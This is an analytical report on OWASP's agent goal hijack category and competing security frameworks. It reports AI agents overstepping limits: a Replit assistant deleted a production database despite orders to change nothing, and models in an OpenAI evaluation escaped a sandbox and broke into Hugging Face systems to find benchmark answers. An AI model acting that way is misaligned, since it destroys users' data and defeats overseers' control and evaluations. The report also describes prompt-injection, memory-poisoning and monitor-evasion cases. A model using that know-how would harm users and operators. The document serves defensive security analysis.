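A classifier that blocks steps scoring 0.5 or more will miss every step of a plan whose FS is above 0.5. If the highest harm score is 0.3, for example, FS is 0.7 and the classifier blocks nothing. All 14 plans had an FS of 1, the maximum, so a stricter threshold would not have blocked any of them.

AlignmentCheck, a tool that tests whether each step fits the user's stated goal, didn't help either. It correctly passed every step, because the steps did serve that goal. But they broke the operator's policy, and comparing them with the user's request cannot reveal that.

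The researchers' defence uses a separate model to check whether the whole plan violates a specific policy clause before any agent starts work. It also uses fixed rules to track where data goes. Together, the model and the rules caught all ten bad plans with no false alarms.

That result is weaker than it sounds. A plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the same checking model had called it unsafe, so the model was bound to catch all ten. The test for false alarms included only eight harmless requests. A check that wrongly flagged one harmless plan in five would still clear all eight about 17% of the time.

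Ahad and colleagues also argue that FIDES and CaMeL would not close the gap, because both apply their rules only after each step has passed as clean. But FIDES might still block the last step, because it has rules on who may see each piece of data.

The study gives some support to checking plans as a whole, which is also one of the better reasons for ASI01. But a check built around the user's goal would have approved all of these plans. The case doesn't fit ASI01, because nobody redirected the agent. Ahad and colleagues map it to excessive agency.

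### The 2026 LLM top ten and its incident data

OWASP's newest ranking moves excessive agency up three places and leaves prompt injection first. The table compares the two editions, based on Invicti's account.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
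| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

An appendix maps all ten risks to the agentic top ten and eight other frameworks. Invicti also reports that two entries refer directly to the agentic list: excessive agency and unbounded consumption, which covers attacks that run up computing costs. OWASP's reference under excessive agency is for cases where the model is an actor in its own right, so for a developer whose agent has too much power, that entry is at least as natural a route to the agentic list as the one on prompt injection.

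For this edition, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and practitioners' votes for three-quarters. Both the incidents and the votes supported ranking excessive agency higher. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone.

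Prompt injection's first place is hard to explain by the ranks alone. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each risk's two ranks using those weights. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best by incidents, so its average would have been at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

The vote and the data agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure, which apparently came second in both. The average of its two ranks would have been 2, enough for first place. Prompt injection must therefore have had a large lead in the vote, or OWASP used another scoring method or its own judgement.

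OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it explains, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and says low counts mean the defences are working.

That is plausible, but a low count has other possible explanations. The number of recorded cases is roughly

A × s × d × c

where A is the number of attempts by attackers and researchers, s is the share that succeed, d is the share of successes that reach a public database, and c is the share of those that OWASP files under prompt injection. Suppose d is 10% and c is 50%. If 10,000 attempts succeed 2% of the time, the database will contain 10 cases. It will also contain 10 if 1,000 attempts succeed 20% of the time. Defences are strong in one case and weak in the other, but the count is the same.

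The count could also be low because the data comes from vulnerability databases, which record flaws in products whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak has a record even though Microsoft knew of no attacks that used it. A hidden instruction in one candidate's CV would probably never get a record.

Classification could have a similar effect. If OWASP assigned each incident to only one risk, it may have counted an injection that leaked data as sensitive information disclosure. It could have counted an attack like the one on Cline as a supply chain risk. Some of the incidents behind the rise of excessive agency may also have started with an injection.

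Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top by incidents, and OWASP instead took this gap as a sign that practitioners underestimate the risk. Treating the two gaps differently is partly reasonable, since a recorded incident is evidence that something went wrong, while a missing record proves little. But if OWASP treats a high count as evidence that a risk is serious and a low count as evidence that teams are fighting it, no count could move prompt injection down the list. OWASP would need to specify in advance what result would change its interpretation.

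Researchers can test the defence effect with other data. Companies could publish how many injection attempts their systems block and how many succeed. Many blocked attempts for each success would support OWASP's explanation, and few attempts of any kind would count against it. Companies will miss some successful attacks, so researchers could also put weakly defended decoy agents online and record what attackers send them.

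Laboratory tests cast doubt on models' own resistance as the explanation for the low count. In *BrowseSafe++*, for example, attackers who could revise their injections often succeeded. Either other safeguards stop most real attacks, or few attackers have tried that hard, or many successful attacks never reach a public database.

OWASP's quarterly round-ups cannot settle the question because they cover only selected cases, with just six in the report for April to June 2026. Reclassifying a random sample of the 6,639 incidents would be more useful. Analysts could record how each incident started and what damage it did, which would show how many injections OWASP had filed under other risks. They could also record whether the attacker changed the agent's plan, a single action or only an answer, so that goal hijacks could be counted separately from other prompt injections.

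## Who has adopted the goal hijack entry, and what others propose instead

Many organisations now cite ASI01, but it is hard to find one that has changed a requirement because of it. Most use the code to index a risk or a control they already had. Government cyber agencies recommend some of the same checks without using the entry's name.

### Endorsements at launch

OWASP's December 2025 press release included 19 endorsements. Five came from members of the list's review board, and at least four more came from people or companies that had worked on the list. None of the endorsers described applying the list to an agent, but it had been published only a day earlier.

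The endorsement with the most weight is from Apostol Vassilev, who leads NIST's work on adversarial AI and called the guidance "timely, technically sound, and immediately actionable". Vassilev also sat on the review board, so he was praising a list he had helped to check, and his praise doesn't commit NIST to using it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues quote an unnamed national cyber security agency that reviewed the document and found it "phenomenal".

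Several endorsers sell related products. HUMAN, a security company, put goal hijacking first among the threats it highlighted, then recommended its own product, AgenticTrust, for "verifying intent". Palo Alto Networks' endorsement came from a vice president for Prisma AIRS, its AI security product.

The commercial tie is closest for ASI01 itself, because the person who led the entry is a director at Zenity, which sells security for agents. In an article on Zenity's site, the lead argues that stopping goal hijack requires "runtime intent analysis" and describes Zenity's "intent-based engine", which steps in when an agent acts. The tie doesn't make the advice wrong, and many of the field's experts work at such companies, but it is a reason to judge intent checks by their test results, which are mixed so far.

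In the launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues also listed large companies that already used OWASP's work on agents, but all of their examples concern earlier documents. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services refer to the threat guide, Nvidia cites a guide to threat modelling, and GoDaddy has deployed a proposal for naming agents. These examples show that the project had influence before December 2025, but not that the companies adopted ASI01.

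### Frameworks and products that cite the entry

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, maintains a catalogue of AI risks and controls for financial firms. The catalogue, *AI Governance Framework* (2026), reached its third version in October. Its index of references links to six of OWASP's ten entries, including ASI01, but FINOS uses its own names for the risks. It lists ten risks for advanced AI systems, such as prompt injection, tool chain manipulation and "agent state persistence poisoning", and none of them is called goal hijack.

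The dates also suggest that the framework uses ASI01 only as a label. Tetrate (2025), a software company, announced six pairs of agentic risks and mitigations for the framework in October 2025, two months before OWASP published the entry. The threat guide, available since February, may have influenced these pairs, but ASI01 could have done so only as a draft.

FINOS's *Agent Action Authorization Bypass* is an example of what a bank reads instead of OWASP's goal hijack entry. It describes a customer enquiry agent that gains access to a payment interface and starts making transfers, either because it misread a customer's request or because of a malicious injection. FINOS treats the agent's access to the interface as the failure. A bank that blocks this access prevents the transfers in both cases, without having to work out whether anyone changed the agent's goal. Restricting access helps less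 when an assistant leaves an urgent message out of a summary, because the assistant never exceeds its permissions.

Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)* maps the company's Agent Governance Toolkit to the list. Microsoft describes the mapping as an internal self-assessment, not a certification. The document lists eleven risks, up to an "ASI11", although OWASP published ten. Customers can use it to find relevant features, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft built any of them because of ASI01.

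LatticeFlow comes closer to a requirement. It turns OWASP's list into 41 controls, four of them for ASI01, and adds pass-or-fail tests. A company that adopted these would have new rules to comply with, although one of the tests only checks for a sentence in the system prompt.

In *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Trent (2026) proposes treating a change to an agent's goal like a change to code, with review, version history and an audit trail. This would be a real change for many teams but would take little effort. Trent also suggests an alert when the keywords in an agent's objective shift suddenly. An attacker could probably avoid triggering it by making an added step sound like part of the original task. Trent is a blogger and doesn't report trying either suggestion on a working system.

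### How researchers use the category

Among research papers, *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* makes the most demanding use of ASI01. An auditor can apply the paper's three-part rule only if the software records the goal as a separate item and links it to the context, reasoning, decisions and actions that follow. The category therefore changes what developers who want the audit must build.

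*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses the whole list as an index. Each of its 451 records within the list's scope has one or more OWASP codes. ASI01 applies when an attacker's text redirects an agent's "objective, decisions, or action path". "Action path" is broad enough to cover almost any successful injection against an agent. The researchers warn that the codes are a search aid and do not estimate severity or real-world risk.

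Their rule for rogue agents (ASI10) also broadens that entry to include agents that attackers operate themselves. It could therefore cover the breach of Mexican government agencies, where the AI tools did what their users asked.

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents, treats ASI01 as prompt injection. It matches the entry to two controls: filters that keep malicious text out of the agent's context, and scans of "skills", which are add-on instructions for agents. It chooses these on the grounds that direct and indirect injection are the main routes of attack. Neither control checks the agent's goal, so a team would have learned as much from LLM01.

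*Bad Memory* (2026) finds that OWASP's agentic list and AgentDojo, which has 629 security test cases, deal mainly with attacks inside one session. Neither provides a method for testing whether an attack survives into later sessions.

They compare this to cross-site scripting, an attack that gets a website to run a stranger's code in a visitor's browser. An ordinary indirect injection resembles the "reflected" form, in which the code arrives with a single request. An injection that the agent saves in memory resembles the "stored" form, in which the site saves the code and serves it to later visitors. The criticism is a little harsh, since OWASP has an entry on poisoned memory (ASI06), but that entry describes the risk without providing a way to measure it.

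### OWASP's report of June 2026

In June 2026, OWASP published *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, a new edition of its survey of the field. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2025 edition listed plausible threats, while the new one ties nearly every category of risk to documented flaws, vendor advisories or breach reports.

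OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its agentic top ten, including goal hijack (ASI01). Goal hijack is therefore better understood as one of several possible results of prompt injection than as simply the agent version of it.

The mapping does not support the article's headline, though, because it counts categories, not incidents. The result would still be six categories out of ten if nine in ten incidents fell into the other four. OWASP's incident count for its LLM list, two months later, is evidence against the headline.

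Much of the new evidence concerns coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 projects OWASP tracks. The workflow platform n8n had the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. An advisory is a published report of a flaw, so a project whose maintainers look hard for flaws may have more advisories. The totals also don't show how many of the flaws would let an attacker change an agent's goal.

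Two of the incidents in Help Net Security's account have little to do with hijacking an agent's goals. In March 2026, an automated attack bot published two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks depend on, without needing to persuade an agent of anything. People downloaded those versions nearly 47,000 times in three hours.

In the other, from 2025, a Replit coding assistant deleted a production database after being told to change nothing. No attacker was involved. OWASP argues that an attacker using prompt injection would exploit the same permissions that allowed this failure, so safety and security teams should work on them together. This is a good argument for limiting what agents can do, whether or not ASI01 exists.

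### Government guidance

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents. Agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, wrote it. Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, hosts it under the title *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

The agencies never use the term "goal hijack". They write about prompt injection and the confused deputy, and they use "goal misalignment" for agents that go wrong without an attacker. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

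One of the agencies' scenarios would fit ASI01 well. A malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent installs the patch and deletes the logs. Someone applying OWASP's entry might ask whether deleting logs was part of the agent's goal. The agencies point out that the agent had write access across the file system and accepted the request from someone outside the privileged IT group. Checking who made the request would have stopped this without any judgement about goals.

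The agencies don't use OWASP's label, but some of their recommendations are close to ASI01's. They advise operators to monitor for "goal drift" by comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. They also recommend cryptographic integrity checks on task definitions and constraints, which is much of what an intent capsule does. FINOS uses OWASP's label but doesn't include similar checks.

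They don't explain where these ideas came from. They list the agentic top ten as a further resource, and OWASP had consulted Britain's agency while writing it, so either side could have influenced the other. In another passage, they warn that existing frameworks, including OWASP's LLM top ten, may miss attacks unique to agents, but they don't mention there that OWASP had published a separate list for agents five months earlier.

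Zenity's lead welcomed the agentic top ten as formal recognition that agent security "is its own category", but ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, not as a separate discipline. The agencies also go further than ASI01 by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

### How vendors have stretched the entry

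Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI01 — Agent Goal Hijack* contrasts OWASP's entries for prompt injection and goal hijack in a table. The table describes prompt injection as "transient", while goal hijack is "persistent across execution cycles" and turns every available tool against the organisation.

OWASP's text doesn't support that contrast. Neither edition of LLM01 limits an injection to one interaction. ASI01 includes a change in a single decision, which doesn't by itself give an attacker control of every tool.

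Adversa AI's own examples don't fit the table either. Its first attack pattern is EchoLeak, which took one question and one answer. Adversa AI stresses that the hostile email can sit in an inbox for weeks, but the agent hasn't read it during that time and its goal is unchanged, so the delay isn't a lasting effect of the attack.

Another example is a fake email tool whose own code secretly sends the attacker a copy of every message. The agent chooses the right tool, gives it the right recipient and has no reason to suspect a problem. This belongs under supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), and a monitor that watched the agent's goal would not detect the attack.

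The same guide includes sample code for an intent capsule. The code signs the user's original goal but doesn't use it when checking a proposed action. Instead, it checks whether the tool is on an approved list and whether the action contains a phrase that calls for human approval. If the office assistant were allowed to send email, sending old attachments to a stranger would pass the check unless someone had listed a matching phrase.

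Polygraf, another vendor, claims that ASI01 has the most real-world exploits of the ten entries, and it attributes the phrase "the ultimate exploit" to OWASP's announcement. Neither the claim nor the phrase appears in OWASP's launch post or press release. Polygraf also rates the whole category "critical" based on EchoLeak's score of 9.3, which measures one flaw in one product.

The trade press article *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (TechRepublic, 2025) exaggerates a little when it describes the list as built from real incidents rather than theory. Sotiropoulos and colleagues made a similar claim in the launch post, but four of the ten entries there have no named incident.

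### Critics of the list

Few people have criticised the agentic top ten by name. The most direct criticism is in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report credits OWASP with turning scattered research into accessible, testable categories, but says OWASP's framework covers little of a system's life cycle, lacks detail on how attacks appear in practice and is "difficult to operationalize" as a set of controls.

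Cisco was presenting its own framework, so it had some interest in finding gaps. One of its directors, Hyrum Anderson, sat on OWASP's review board and endorsed the list as a "thoroughly validated foundation". His endorsement is compatible with Cisco's complaint, since a risk can be real even if nobody knows quite what to do about it. The complaint is harder to reconcile with Vassilev's "immediately actionable". For ASI01, Cisco and Vassilev are each partly right, because a team can lock its system prompt this week, but recognising that an agent's goal has changed is still a research problem.

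CSO Online's *Managing agentic AI risk* (2025) describes the list as immediately useful but calls for more detail on mitigation and the likelihood of attacks. OWASP doesn't appear to have answered any of these critics directly, though its later publications cover some of the same topics. The June report documents incidents and the November guide gives life-cycle advice, but the likelihood of a goal hijack remains an open question.

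### The confusable deputy and the lethal trifecta

Other writers describe the same attacks without focusing on the agent's goal. David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, treats a language model as an inherently confusable deputy. A developer can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whose authority it is using, but a language model remains confusable.

Under the confused deputy account, a defender should assume that the deputy will be fooled and limit its authority in advance. The term "goal hijack" makes the need for those limits less clear, because it puts the focus on protecting the goal and may suggest that good enough monitoring will do. However, the deputy account is of little help in noticing when an agent is using permitted tools for the wrong purpose.

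Limits on authority can also fail. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers poison the agent's environment so that commands on the approved list ran their code. The list made the attack easier because Cursor approved those commands automatically.

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simpler test. He warns against combining the three properties he saw behind EchoLeak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", as Help Net Security summarises it, builds on this by letting an agent have any two of the properties without human approval but requiring a person in the loop for all three.

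The office assistant has all three. Its developers could remove its ability to send anything outside the company, or have the employee approve each outgoing message. They can decide this before the assistant runs, without reading its plans or defining its goal, which makes this rule easier to apply than anything in ASI01.

But the trifecta is about data theft, and an attacker may want something else. The table applies the three descriptions to cases from earlier sections and to the Replit failure.

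| Case | Goal hijack | Confusable deputy | Lethal trifecta |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes Copilot leak private data (EchoLeak) | Only on OWASP's broad definition | Yes | Yes |
| A planted instruction makes an assistant hide an urgent message | Yes | Yes | No, because no data leaves |
| Howe persuades an invoice agent to put speed above its spending limit | Yes | Yes | No, because the harm is a payment |
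| An agent remembers a supplier's false bank account and pays into it | Doubtful | Yes | No, because the harm is a payment |
| Replit's assistant deletes a database with no attacker | No | No | No |

The confused deputy explanation covers every attack in the table, but that breadth is a weakness in a label. It shows whose authority the attacker borrowed but doesn't distinguish a payment to the wrong account from a complete change of purpose. The term "goal hijack" makes that distinction. It also covers the hidden message, which a team relying on the lethal trifecta would miss.

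### Staged models and layers of intent

A staged model places the change of goal within a longer attack. Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, in *The Agentic Kill Chain*, argue that older models of this kind follow an intruder through a computer network, whereas attacks on agents work through what the agent reads and decides. They divide an attack into four phases:

1. Semantic infection: hostile text enters the model's context window.
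2. Cognitive compromise: the text corrupts the agent's goals, beliefs or plans.
3. Agency propagation: the agent uses its standing with other agents to spread the attack.
4. Systemic execution: the attack causes harm that may be irreversible.

In the first phase, the attacker tries to maximise

p(payload ∈ Cₜ)

which is the probability that the hostile text is in the context window C at time t. The text must also influence what the model writes next without anyone detecting it. The second phase starts only when it reaches the agent's goals, beliefs or plans, so goal hijack falls there.

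Under this model, defenders have several chances to stop an attack. Piccardo and colleagues recommend auditing the context, verifying intent and installing "circuit breakers" that contain the damage mechanically. A team that concentrated on goal hijack might put all its effort into verifying intent.

Not every attack goes through all four phases. EchoLeak, for example, needed no second agent. The researchers tested their model on an invented case of financial fraud, so the model is more useful for organising defences than for showing that they work. ASI01 is also quicker to use when a team has one incident to label and no record of its stages.

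*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) keeps the term "goal hijacking" but classifies where an attacker's influence enters separately from which part of the agent it compromises. An analyst would therefore record a hostile email and a forged message from another agent as different entry points with the same effect. This is tidier than OWASP's list, which mixes effects (ASI01), sources (ASI04) and places (ASI06). The paper also notes that a hijacked agent's reasoning can remain internally coherent, so defenders can't rely on confused reasoning as a sign of an attack.

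Forrester, a research firm that advises security leaders, wants them to look beyond attacks altogether. It defines an agent's intent as the relationship between its assigned objective, its constraints and the path it chooses over time. It then distinguishes five layers:

- what the agent's maker designed it to do
- why the organisation deployed it
- what a person in the user's role may request
- what the user wants
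- what path the agent selected

The customer data example from Ahad and colleagues falls outside ASI01, but an analyst could use these layers to locate the conflict between what the user wanted and what the organisation allowed. Forrester's own example is an OpenAI evaluation in which models that were still pursuing the objective they had been given escaped a restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while looking for benchmark answers.

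The five layers give a security team more to compare, but the last one is as hard to observe as a goal. Forrester suggests reading the agent's reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem, but the attacker's injected text may have shaped that reasoning too. A team that uses the term "goal hijack" at least knows to look for an outside source, which it can find and delete.
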